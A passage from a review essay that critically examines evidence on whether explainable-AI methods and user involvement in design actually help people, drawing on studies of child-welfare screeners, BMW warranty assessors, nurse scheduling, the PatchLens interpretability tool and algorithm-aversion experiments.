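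Some of the text was also close to advertising. The researchers instructed the language model to mention any accuracy improvements reported in the original studies. In the circuit board scenario, participants read that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This scenario had the largest rise in perceived understanding and one of the two largest in trust. A reader could reasonably trust a prediction more after reading that sentence without understanding the heatmap any better.

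Participants spent about 5% longer on pages that had the text, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The text may have made the charts quicker to read, or people may have skimmed it. A five-question comprehension test would have helped tell these apart.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. They searched the titles and abstracts for terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", which left 253 papers. They read these and found that 16 were off topic, 109 had no human evaluation, and 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, included some test of their method on people.

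The true share is almost certainly higher, because Suh and colleagues' count misses papers that tested their method on people but described this differently in the abstract. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Suh and colleagues also mention an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated explanations with users. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people. This is a fair defence of their general point, but not of their paper's title.

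A third estimate comes from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. User studies appeared in 11% of the papers. In 56%, researchers claimed to test faithfulness, meaning whether the explanation matches what the model actually does. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so these percentages are approximate. A computer can run faithfulness tests without users, but the tests don't show whether anyone understands the explanation.

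Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Four had evaluated the explanations with user studies. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same number had trouble explaining results to end users. Still, about three-quarters found the methods moderately or significantly helpful. They may well be right, since someone debugging a model can see whether the bug goes away. But that benefit doesn't carry over to a nurse, who can't check an explanation this way.

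They propose that researchers say what an explanation is for, and how anyone could tell that it had failed, before inventing more methods; 77% of the papers proposed a new one. One objection is that deep learning advanced by trial and error long before anyone had much theory. They reply that deep learning engineers could see predictions improving, whereas explainability has no comparable signal of progress. This seems to me a good argument for testing explanations on the tasks they are meant to help with, though such testing doesn't require everyone to agree on definitions first.

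### Missing baselines and placebo explanations

User studies of explanations often test too little to support their conclusions. Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the user studies they analysed fall short on criteria such as reproducibility, discussion of limitations, and comparison with a baseline or placebo explanation. Participants also tend to differ from the people who would use the system, and the study settings from those where they would use it.

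A baseline, such as a group of nurses who see only the score, shows what would have happened without the explanation. A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but contains no useful information, for example "high risk, because the patient's data match a high-risk pattern". If the placebo raises trust as much as the real reasons do, people are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. Truss and colleagues had a baseline, the chart alone, but no placebo, so any fluent paragraph might have produced part of their gain.

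Suh and colleagues found more basic weaknesses among their 128 papers. Thirteen didn't say how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others asked little more than whether participants thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an alternative full of grammatical mistakes. Medical research has similar problems. *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts*, a survey of tests with medical practitioners, reports that researchers left out details of how they ran the tests and seldom checked for statistical significance, which leads to over-optimistic conclusions.

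A decent test can be small. A hospital could prepare 20 past cases, five of them with wrong predictions, and randomly assign nurses to see the score alone, the score with a placebo explanation, or the score with the real explanation. The researchers would record each decision and how long it took, then ask about satisfaction at the end. Because the share of wrong predictions may differ from what nurses see at work, the researchers should report results for correct and wrong predictions separately. With a few dozen nurses the results would be rough, but they would show how nurses decide when the prediction is wrong, which a satisfaction survey doesn't measure.

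### What explanations do for the people who get them

Rong and colleagues' most consistent finding across the 97 papers was that explanations improved perceived understanding. Results for tested understanding, usability and trust were mixed, and explanations did not make systems seem fairer. Letting people interact with a model tended to help on all the measures. Similarly, many of the professionals Hoffman and colleagues interviewed wanted to try unusual cases for themselves.

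Explanations do not always increase clinicians' trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review in which clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations could raise trust, while confusing or poorly matched ones had no effect or lowered it. In the paper's own interviews at a Danish online clinic, psychologists liked seeing the evidence for and against each prediction, but they would rely on the tool only for low-risk work such as screening before an interview. They also sensibly wanted continuing data on how well the tool performed, which an explanation could not supply.

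A good explanation can lower trust. If it reveals that a model is relying on something irrelevant, the user should trust the model less. A study that counts every increase in trust as an improvement would give such an explanation a worse score, even though it exposed a flaw in the model.

Evidence on decisions is somewhat more favourable. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations improved people's performance on average, and the effect apparently depended on the explanation, the task and the user's expertise. They also cite experiments in which heatmaps helped domain experts detect manufacturing defects and read medical images. In this work, circuit-board inspectors found 93% of defects with heatmaps, up from 82%, and were no slower.

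Heatmaps may suit that job unusually well. The inspector can look at the spot the map highlights on the board and see whether a component is missing. But when a bar shows that heart rate added 0.14 to a patient's risk, a nurse can confirm only that the heart rate is high, not that it deserved that much weight.

Explanations can also do harm that outlasts the decision. Truss and colleagues describe research in which people received correct advice with incorrect explanations, picked up the faulty reasoning, and kept using it after they stopped working with the AI. A study that only checked whether people made the right decision with the AI's help would have missed this. The IntelliLung physicians feared the same effect when they asked for the simplified rules to be removed.

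## Does involvement make explainable systems more usable?

Researchers could test whether involvement makes explainable systems more usable by having two teams design explanations for the same sepsis alert, one with nurses' help and one without, on equal budgets and schedules. Nurses who had not helped with the design would then try the explanations.

The experiment would also need several teams that involve users and several that don't, so that researchers can separate the effect of involvement from differences between designers. With only one team on each side, a gifted designer working alone could beat a mediocre one who had plenty of help. Running so many teams would be expensive, which is probably why researchers rarely attempt it.

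None of the projects that follow ran this test, and only one, on matching papers to reviewers, came close. Rambach and colleagues mentioned no such comparison among 37 clinical projects, although those projects reported many benefits. Researchers often compare an explanation with no explanation instead. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, lists nine that did so. Those studies can show whether an explanation helps, but not whether users should have helped design it.

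### Highlights built around the task

Organisers of large academic conferences must find a suitable reviewer for each paper. A model scores how relevant each candidate is, and a person picks one from a shortlist, typically under time pressure. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe how their group at Carnegie Mellon University worked with Nihar Shah, an expert on peer review, to find out what else would help that person choose.

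In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment using a simplified version of the job, in which participants matched a summary to the right article from several candidates. Some saw only the model's relevance scores. Others also saw passages highlighted by general-purpose methods such as SHAP. Another group saw highlights from a new method, designed with Shah, that marks the sentences and phrases in each candidate that resemble the summary.

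People made worse decisions with highlights from popular general-purpose explanation methods than with the scores alone, although most who saw those highlights believed they helped. People with the new highlights did better than either group. In one example, the general-purpose methods failed to emphasize a phrase about rising river levels, the detail that distinguished the right article from the others.

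The expert's help may have led to the better design, but the methods also serve different purposes. SHAP highlights words that influenced the model's score, while the new method points to text worth comparing and doesn't explain the model. A developer who thought hard about the task might have come up with the new method alone. Shah was also a co-author of the study, and the participants were not conference organisers. The experiment is therefore good evidence for designing around a task, but weaker evidence that involving people leads to such a design.

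The group's other project tested explanations on real fraud analysts, who decide whether to accept online purchases when a model is unsure. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), analysts did this using the transaction details, the model's score and an explanation. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, made the set-up more like the analysts' normal work and reached drastically different conclusions. None of the three popular explanation methods they tested improved on the score alone.

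None of the three standard explanations was designed with the analysts. The result shows that a company can't count on standard explanations to help its experts, but it doesn't show whether explanations designed with those experts would help. It also matters for teams that do involve users, because a prototype that succeeds in a simplified test may fail in a realistic one.

### Same model, different screens

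Some experiments have kept the model constant and changed only how people access its explanations. In *Explainability Assistant*, Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues (2026) gave three energy specialists the same forecasting model and explanation methods, first through a dashboard and then through a chat interface. The specialists answered 14 of 15 questions correctly with the dashboard and all 15 with the chat. All three gave the chat the highest rating for ease of use.

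The two interfaces differed by only one answer, and everyone had practised on the dashboard before trying the chat. A health-care version of the comparison, *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), recruited ten people and excluded five of them during quality control.

*From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021) had a larger sample of 103 people, randomly assigned to use a bank's credit system with or without an extra tool for exploring explanations. The paper calls the extended version "user-centred", but the design came from a philosopher's theory of explanation. Still, the experiment shows that comparing two interfaces on a hundred newcomers is feasible. A team could use the same kind of test to compare a co-designed explanation with one that engineers had made alone.

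### A year with child-welfare screeners

Child-protection screeners in the United States decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A Colorado county was introducing a model that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of work with 19 of the county's social workers and supervisors to make the score usable.

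The researchers first watched screeners decide without the model. Teams spent five to ten minutes on a case, much of it weighing "risk factors" against "protective factors". Three teams then tried the score on past cases and tended to ignore it when it clashed with their own view. One team said, "Wish we knew how we got to the score." The researchers mocked up five explanation screens and asked for reactions. In a later test, they asked screeners after each case which screens had helped.

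| Screen | What screeners said about the mock-up | What the team did | Helpful in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors behind this score | The most useful, but risk and protective factors should be side by side | Made it the default and added that view | 92% of case analyses |
| Sandbox for changing a factor | Might look like advice on what to do, but could help supervisors | Kept it for the test | 16% |
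| Similar past cases | Could bias decisions | Left it out of the decision tool | Not tested |
| Importance of each factor overall | Intuitive, but too much during a case and better for training | Kept it for the test | 0% |
| Patterns among past cases with the same score | Too much during a case, but useful for training | Kept it for the test | 21% |

Working with screeners also changed the tool's vocabulary. Developers say that a factor makes a "positive contribution" when it raises the score, but a higher risk score is bad news to a screener. The tool therefore calls factors "risk" or "protective" instead.

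In the interviews, screeners asked for what-if explanations that would show how to reduce a child's risk. When they saw the sandbox, they worried that people would read it as advice on reducing risk. The model cannot give such advice because it has learned which factors are associated with removal from home, not which ones cause it. The physicians in the ventilator project similarly changed their minds about simplified rules.

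The formal test began with 12 data and social scientists who had never worked in child welfare, followed by 13 of the screeners. Each person read case descriptions, saw the score and the explanations, and made a decision. The test exposed more faults. The screen listed over 400 factors, most with almost no influence, so the revised version shows ten by default. A child's age appeared both as a number and as a set of age bands, which could seem contradictory, so the team merged them. The team also reworded entries such as "child has siblings: false" to "child does not have siblings". One participant saw that missing birth dates for two parents counted as protective and couldn't imagine why.

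Zytek and colleagues explained a regression, a type of model researchers often describe as easy to understand. They concluded that understandable factors may matter more to users than a simple model. Without the screeners, a team that chose its model for simplicity could easily have missed this.

The study did not measure whether Sibyl improved decisions. The descriptions were real, but the researchers generated the accompanying data to protect privacy, so the decisions could not be compared with true outcomes. No screener saw the score without explanations, and the screeners were judging a tool they had helped to shape. Their favourite screen was also the one that opened first, which may have influenced their preference.

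The 12 outsiders found the default screen helpful in 91% of their analyses, almost the same share as the screeners, so loyalty to their own design can't fully explain the screeners' opinion. But the outsiders were poor judges of what the job requires. They said they had relied heavily on the model in 46% of cases, compared with 16% for screeners, and one deferred to it completely after failing to follow the case description.

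### Repair costs at BMW

When car owners ask BMW to help pay for a repair that the warranty doesn't cover, the company's assessors decide what percentage to pay, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. BMW had a model that closely matched past decisions, but staff were reluctant to rely on it because they couldn't see how it reached its results.

Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, propose six phases for adding explanations to such a model:

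1. Identify the stakeholders and group them by role.
2. Find out which kinds of explanation they consider useful.
3. Design ways of presenting the chosen kind.
4. Build the explanation system.
5. Test whether the explanations are technically sound.
6. Ask the stakeholders to evaluate the result.

In the second phase, 36 people rated descriptions of feature importance, rules, similar cases and counterfactuals. Sixteen were assessors, 12 were IT specialists, and eight were business specialists, auditors or managers. Team leaders had helped refine the questions in focus groups.

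The developers had expected people to prefer rules, because the company already used rules to process simpler requests, but people preferred feature importance. Haas and colleagues suspect that years of trouble with an overgrown rule system had put people off rules. The developers had also expected managers and auditors to want an overview of the model, but these groups also preferred to look at individual cases. In the sixth phase, 23 stakeholders compared two text formats and two charts. The favourite, which the developers hadn't foreseen either, was a text that contrasted the reasons for paying with the reasons for paying less.

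Without the surveys, the developers would probably have built a different system. Nobody knows whether it would have been less usable, because the developers didn't build and test the rules. The first survey may also have been a weak basis for the choice. People rated every method as useful, and Haas and colleagues suspect that many hadn't understood from the written descriptions how the methods differed.

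In the final survey, the median answer was "agree" to three statements: that the explanation increased trust, that the person would follow the suggestion because of it, and that it would help them finish faster. The survey had no comparison group and recorded opinions about speed, not how long people took. BMW funded the research and employed two of the researchers. Accuracy would have been difficult to measure because there is no correct level of generosity for a company, and the model imitates assessors' past decisions.

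In the fifth phase, the researchers made tiny changes to the inputs, such as a slightly different mileage or one month's difference in the car's age. The two most important factors nearly always stayed the same, but the top five changed in about half of the cases. A user survey would almost certainly have missed this weakness, because an assessor who reads one explanation at a time can't notice it. Involving stakeholders can't replace technical tests, and a clear, popular explanation may still give too much weight to its fourth and fifth reasons.

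### PatchLens and its redesign

PatchLens is a browser tool that lets people without AI training examine the inside of a large language model. The model works out its next word through a stack of layers, and a technique called logit lens shows users which words each layer's unfinished result is closest to. Another technique, activation patching, lets them copy an internal state from one prompt into another and see whether the output changes. In the tool's main example, a user drags a cell from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" onto the same sentence about the Colosseum, and the model's answer changes from Rome to Paris.

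*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) began with a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who tried logit lens in a programming notebook. Nine of the ten who finished found potentially interesting behaviour in the model. But ten of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the usual way of displaying the results, and the programming got in their way. Several wanted to change something inside the model, because they couldn't tell which information it actually used just by observing it. The team responded with a grid of readable words, drag-and-drop patching and guided exercises with prompts known to work.

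Ten students from a later cohort of the same summer school tried the first complete version of the tool for two hours. Nine filled in the System Usability Scale (SUS), and their scores averaged 51.9 and ranged from 32.5 to 75. The students couldn't navigate the tool without outside help, so the team built in a walkthrough. The team also explained one unclear control, removed a puzzling colour and fixed a bug that produced misleading results when a prompt ended with a space. They declined to make the grid less crowded, as some students wanted, because they wanted to show many layers at once. They also turned down a request to allow patching several places at a time, to keep the idea simple.

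The researchers then randomly assigned 61 online participants without a formal AI background to PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, a widely used tool that teaches how language models are built.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
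| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

On the knowledge test, PatchLens users gave 1.2 fewer correct answers than Transformer Explainer users. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 fewer to 0.3 more, so Transformer Explainer may have taught people more, or the two tools may be about equal. One question used a term that only Transformer Explainer taught, and leaving it out narrows the gap to 0.9. PatchLens users still rated their own understanding at least as highly as Transformer Explainer users did, so once again people's opinions of an explanation didn't match their performance.

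Of the four ratings of the experience, only mental demand clearly differed between the tools. The difference in prompts is much larger, but PatchLens shows nothing until someone runs a prompt, and its exercises suggest that learners write their own. Still, people used the exercises imaginatively. After an exercise showing that the model has only the information in the prompt, one participant typed, "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday".

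PatchLens scored 59.1 on the System Usability Scale (SUS) in the later study, 7.2 points higher than in the pilot. Lincroft and colleagues rightly do not attribute the increase to the redesign, because the pilot participants were philosophy students with an instructor, while the later participants worked alone online. Both tools scored below the usual benchmark of 68, and participants again complained about the layout.

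The comparison with Transformer Explainer can't show what the workshop and pilot contributed either, because the two tools teach different things in different ways. A third group using the pilot version of PatchLens would have shown whether the redesign helped, though not whether the team could have made the same improvements without users. Any team that keeps its old prototype could add such a group to its final test, but it would need to recruit more people.

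### A chart that nurses misread

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) developed a prototype that forecasts how many nurses a ward will need and suggests changes to the shift plan. They based their process on ISO 9241-210. In a co-design session, an experienced shift planner helped them decide how to divide the forecasts into shifts. Sixteen staff at one hospital then tried several versions of the prototype while wearing eye-tracking glasses. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, and four were nurses who work the planned shifts.

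Each participant saw six suggestions with explanations and six without. A typical explanation was "reduction of overstaffing". The researchers counted 32 favourable comments about the explanations, 13 neutral ones and four unfavourable ones. Yet participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 of the six without, and their confidence hardly changed. Three participants complained of too much information. Another three never noticed the explanations, a problem that better wording would not solve.

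People spent an average of 65% of their viewing time on the shift plan when explanations were on the screen, compared with 73% without them. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations reassured people, so they checked less themselves. That would be worrying, but the drop may also reflect the time people needed to read the extra text. The study counted how many suggestions participants accepted but didn't score whether they accepted the right ones, so it can't show whether their decisions got worse.

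Participants had more trouble with the forecast chart. A line showed the most likely value, and a shaded band around it showed other plausible values. A wide band meant an uncertain forecast, but participants often looked for the day when the band was highest, even after reading a note that explained the chart. Their average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale when the band was visible. Lower confidence makes sense when a forecast is uncertain, but much of the drop here probably came from confusion, as one participant asked what they were supposed to do with the uncertainty.

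A team can follow the recommended process, consult an expert and still produce a chart that its users misread. A planner who knows which shifts a ward uses can't predict how 16 colleagues will read a shaded band. The test revealed the problem while the tool was still a prototype. Rollwagen and colleagues now recommend trying simpler signals, such as coloured risk categories or a written warning when a forecast is very uncertain. These may work better, but they also need testing.

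### Results from routine use

Rollwagen and colleagues also describe a scheduling tool that hospital staff have used in their normal work. In July 2026, Shia and colleagues reported on its introduction among 156 nurses. The tool writes complete shift plans and uses feature importance to explain its workload predictions. Scheduling took substantially less time and produced fewer errors than before, and nurses who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied.

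This evidence is in some ways more informative than a prototype test because of the number of people involved and the real working conditions. But a tool that writes the whole plan would probably save time even without explanations. The link between reading explanations and satisfaction also doesn't show that the explanations caused the satisfaction, since satisfied nurses may be more willing to read them.

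### What would have happened without the users?

Design teams learn as they go, and this is the main obstacle to drawing causal conclusions from these projects, as from the clinical ones. To isolate the effect of involvement, a control team would need to make the same number of attempts without any users.

A separate problem arises when the people who helped design a tool also evaluate it. The Sibyl screeners had seen the ideas behind its interface over many months, so a newly hired screener might find the tool harder to use. At BMW, both surveys went to the same pool of stakeholders. Lincroft and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting newcomers, but the newcomers differed from the philosophy students whose comments had shaped the tool. Ideally, evaluators would do the same job as the co-designers but would never have seen the tool.

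Small samples are a further limit. Suppose individual SUS scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and a team wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 7.2 points, the size of the rise in the PatchLens scores. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / 7.2)² ≈ 121

Comparing two versions of one tool would therefore take more than 240 people. Few hospitals can spare that many nurses for an experiment, although several could pool their results.

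Supporters of user testing can reply, with good reason, that a design team rarely needs to measure an average effect. If three of 16 people don't notice an explanation, the team can tell without a control group that it should make the explanation easier to see. It can also choose "child does not have siblings" over "child has siblings: false" without a randomised trial.

Involvement works best for faults that are easy to see and fix. The note explaining the uncertainty chart was sensible but failed, so teams have to test their fixes too. Users also can't report faults they don't notice. In the paper-matching experiment, most people shown the general-purpose highlights thought they were being helped when their decisions were getting worse. To catch such faults, teams need to give users tasks with known answers as well as collect their comments.

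Computers can help screen out weak explanations before people spend time on them. Chen and Talwalkar's SimEvals method trains a separate model to do the user's task from the same information the user would see. If adding an explanation doesn't make that model more accurate, the explanation may contain little useful information. The SimEvals results for fraud detection agreed with those from the analysts. The method is only a first filter, because it can't show whether a person will misread the explanation or never look at it.

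The argument that involvement helps find faults also supports testing with users more than it supports giving them a share in design decisions. The 12 outsiders who tried Sibyl helped find basic problems without having any say in the design. Simkute goes further in the doctoral thesis *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (2024), arguing, partly from a study of scientists and software developers, that explanations for experts should come from continuing collaboration with developers, along with training and support. Simkute does not test whether tools made this way are more usable.

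Closer involvement is most likely to help where a good decision depends on knowledge of the job. The screeners objected to the screen showing similar past cases because their profession discourages deciding one child's case by its resemblance to another's. They feared it would lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. An outsider testing that screen would probably have found it clear, interesting and easy to use.

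## Does taking part make people more willing to use a system?

Spending a year helping to shape Sibyl may have made the screeners more willing to use it. This is unknown because Zytek and colleagues had no comparison group of screeners who had not taken part.

Taking part could increase acceptance in at least three ways. Suppose a nurse helps design a sepsis alert. The alert may fit her work better because she told the developers which laboratory results arrive late. She may feel it is partly hers and defend it to colleagues. Or she may have learned what it can do and when to ignore it, so it no longer worries her.

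A hospital would want to know which of these explains the effect. If the alert fits the job better, nurses who never met the developers should like it too, and a few good participants are enough. If the nurse has learned how it works, a training session might do as well and cost less. If the nurse feels ownership of the alert, the benefit is limited to those who took part.

### Taking part and caring about the result

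In 1989, Henri Barki and Jon Hartwick separated two things that researchers had been mixing up. Participation is what users do during development, such as attending workshops or testing prototypes. Psychological involvement is a state of mind, which Abelein and colleagues quote them as defining as "the importance and personal relevance of a system to a user". (Barki and Hartwick called it just "user involvement", which is confusing because many other researchers use that phrase for the activities.)

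People can take part in developing a system without caring about it, and the reverse is also possible. A nurse whose manager sends her to four workshops on a sepsis alert may still think the alert has nothing to do with her, while a colleague who attended none may care about it a great deal because one of her patients died of sepsis.

The kind of participation seems to affect whether people end up caring about the system. Harris and Weistroffer (2009), in *A New Look at the Relationship between User Involvement in Systems Development*, describe a study in which Kirsch and Beath interviewed 43 managers, project leaders and users from eight software projects. In some projects, users and developers shared a substantial part of the work, which was associated with success. In others, users had only a token role or went along with whatever the developers recommended, and neither did much for their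 satisfaction. With token participation, satisfaction seemed to depend on how skilled the developers were. Eight projects are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern suggests that the number of meetings is a poor measure of involvement.

### Sixty years of ordinary software

Researchers studied participation in business software long before explainable AI became a concern, and their reviews have disagreed. Harris and Weistroffer report that a review of studies from 1959 to 1981 found a positive correlation between participation and success in only about a third of them. A review of 19 studies from the following decade found one in slightly more than a third. In 1999, Hwang and Thorn analysed 25 studies together and found a positive relationship. These results may be compatible, since most small studies can miss a weak effect that appears when their results are pooled.

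He and King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, pooled 82 studies and described the benefit of participation as minimal to moderate. It affected attitudes and behaviour more than productivity. He and King suspect that much of the effect on attitudes arose because academics and consultants had promoted participation so heavily. They advise designing participation to get potential users psychologically involved when the main goal is acceptance, and to give developers the knowledge they lack when the goal is productivity. This is sensible, but a project that followed only the advice about acceptance could make people care about a system without learning anything from them.

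Abelein and colleagues collected 133 correlations from 86 studies and found that 123 of them (92%) were positive. They called this evidence of a "robust and transferable effect", but the figure is inflated because they included only statistically significant correlations.

Suppose the true correlation between participation and satisfaction is a weak 0.1, and 1,000 research teams each survey 100 users. About 166 teams would find a significant positive correlation, one or two would find a significant negative one, and the other 830 or so would find nothing significant. A reviewer who counted only the significant results would report that 99% were positive, although most teams had found no clear effect. If there were no relationship, significant results should be split about equally between positive and negative, so 123 positive results against 10 negative ones does suggest a real association,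 unless journals had rejected the negative results. But we can infer very little from these counts about how strong the association is.

The correlations with system use varied widely, from 0.06 to 0.59. Participation or attitude would account for less than 1% of the variation in use at the low end and about a third at the high end. Correlations of activities in the development process with finishing on time and within budget ranged from −0.47 to 0.51.

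Many of the 133 correlations also had nothing to do with taking part. Abelein and colleagues classed 58 of them as "human aspects", which include psychological involvement but also whether users think the system is good and intend to use it. People who think a system is good will tend to be satisfied with it.

Even the correlations that do concern participation don't show that it makes people more willing to use a system. Keen users volunteer more readily, and a well-run project may both invite users and deliver good software. Satisfaction was also by far the most common measure of success. It was used in 50 studies, while system use was measured in 18, so most of this evidence is about whether people liked a system rather than whether they used it.

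Hunton's 1996 study of 726 employees at 59 local newspapers gives better evidence about cause because it compared set levels of influence. Harris and Weistroffer report that average satisfaction was 3.27 among employees with no say, 5.77 among those who could voice opinions, 5.85 among those who could choose between options, and 7.28 among those who could do both. Employees' sense of control and the accuracy of their output followed the same pattern. Choosing may have raised satisfaction only slightly more than voicing opinions because the employees who could only choose had no say in what the options were. Critics of AI projects call a similar arrangement pseudo-participation, but in this study it worked about as well as letting employees voice opinions.

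The effect of participation may also depend on expertise. In a laboratory experiment with 60 statistics students, Saleem found that participation mattered particularly for people who already knew the subject. This result was clear, and a survey of 64 organisations had a similar result. Harris and Weistroffer say the experiment also supported a general effect of participation on acceptance, but the p-values they give for that effect, from 0.20 to 0.89, are far from significant. If the result for experts carries over to AI, leaving out a senior nurse could lose more goodwill than leaving out a new one.

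### A small say over the forecast

Experiments on algorithmic advice usually start from algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm they know to be imperfect even when it outperforms them. In research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to choose a human's forecasts over the algorithm's, even if they had also seen the algorithm do better.

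Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people are more willing to use a model when they have a little control over its estimates. In their first experiment, 288 people at a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Before starting, most had to choose between their own estimates and those of a statistical model that was off by 17.5 points on average. If they chose the model, some had to use its estimates unchanged, while others could adjust each one by up to 10 points or overrule 10 of the 20. A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much people could adjust the estimates.

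Two German teams later tested the idea with other tasks. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, had 157 students forecast an invented share price that averaged about €100. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 people forecast hourly bicycle rentals.

| Experiment | Permitted change to each forecast | Chose the algorithm when they couldn't change it | Chose it when they could |
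|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, laboratory | Up to 10 points | 32% | 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, online | Up to 10 points | 47% | 71% |
| | Up to 5 points | 47% | 71% |
| | Up to 2 points | 47% | 68% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | Up to €5 | 44% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | Up to 50 bicycles | 51% | 74% |

In the laboratory, 73% of participants chose the model when they could overrule half of its estimates, about as many as with the 10-point adjustment. The increase is large and has appeared with three different tasks, which is unusually good evidence for this field.

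The most surprising result is that people found the option to change an estimate by two points nearly as attractive as the option to change it by ten, although two points can hardly correct a bad estimate. They didn't use their full allowance, adjusting by an average of 1.33 points when they could change two and by 5 when they could change ten. They also chose before seeing any of the model's estimates, so they couldn't have learned more about it than anyone else had. Neither a better fit nor better knowledge explains this result well. People apparently like to keep some say in a decision, even if it can barely improve the outcome.

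This effect could wear off once people see the errors, so Dietvorst and colleagues ran a third experiment with 818 people and two rounds of forecasts. In the first round, the researchers decided who could adjust the model. Those who could were more satisfied, thought better of the model, and more often chose to use it again after learning how they had done. But both rounds took place in one session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last for the years that a nurse may need to put up with an alert.

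Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether explaining the model, like letting people adjust its forecasts, would make them more willing to use it. Half of their participants saw graphs of how the model used each factor, such as temperature and time of day. Of the people who had to choose, 64% picked the model after seeing the graphs and 60% without them. By my calculation, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 11 percentage points lower with the graphs to 18 higher, so the graphs may have helped somewhat or not at all. They also did not clearly change the effect of letting people adjust the forecasts.

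This is one of the few experiments to test the effects of explanation and influence separately, and influence increased acceptance much more. But participants saw the graphs only once, before making any forecasts, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone had studied them. Explaining each forecast might have worked better.

### A say in how the algorithm works

The results are weaker for choosing what goes into the model than for correcting its forecasts. Choosing what goes in is more like taking part in development, since people correct forecasts after development is over.

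Gubaydullina and colleagues let another group of students decide only how heavily the forecasting computer should count investors' mood, on four levels, and not change its forecasts afterwards. In this group 58% chose the computer, compared with 44% of those with no influence and 69% of those who could adjust the output. The researchers concluded that influence over the input increases willingness to use the computer less than influence over the output does, because the rise from 44% to 58% was not statistically significant. With only about 52 people per group, though, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 33. The gap between 58% and 69% could also be due to chance. The instructions also told students that investors' mood was the least important of the four factors, so they may have felt that their decision mattered little.

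In another paper entitled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) compared more kinds of control in online experiments. Letting people choose the algorithm used for training reduced their aversion, but letting them change the inputs did not. People with control over both the process and the output were no more willing to use the system than people with control over only one. The experiments only partly confirmed the earlier findings on output control, and Cheng and Chouldechova point to problems with reproducing them.

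Other research suggests that people like to choose a system's model or behaviour. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems (2024)* cites work in which users who could select and tune a forecasting model were more satisfied and made fewer adjustments later. They didn't always find the best model but were often good at avoiding the worst. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), people playing a cooperative game judged an AI partner more predictable and effective when they could control how it behaved.

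### Vending machines in Tokyo

Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, studied this question in a real workplace, a Tokyo-area company whose workers decided which drinks to stock in its vending machines. Kawaguchi built an algorithm that recommended products for each machine every week and used the resulting sales to update its estimates. In simulations, the algorithm increased revenue.

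In the field, workers on average ignored the algorithm's advice. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), where Kawaguchi works, they mainly blamed the extra work, and high performers were especially likely to ignore the advice. Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict how new products would sell and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting point. This made workers, especially high performers, more willing to follow its advice. A separate HKUST summary (2023) describes the improvement as slight and says it was greater for more experienced workers, which fits Saleem's finding about people who know the subject.

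The workers may have felt that the algorithm was partly theirs. But an algorithm that starts from a worker's own predictions will also tend to recommend things the worker already believes in, so the worker can follow its advice without changing their mind. To separate these explanations, a company could use some workers' predictions without telling them, and tell others that it was using their predictions when it wasn't. The second condition would involve deceiving employees, so it would probably be better to test it in a laboratory.

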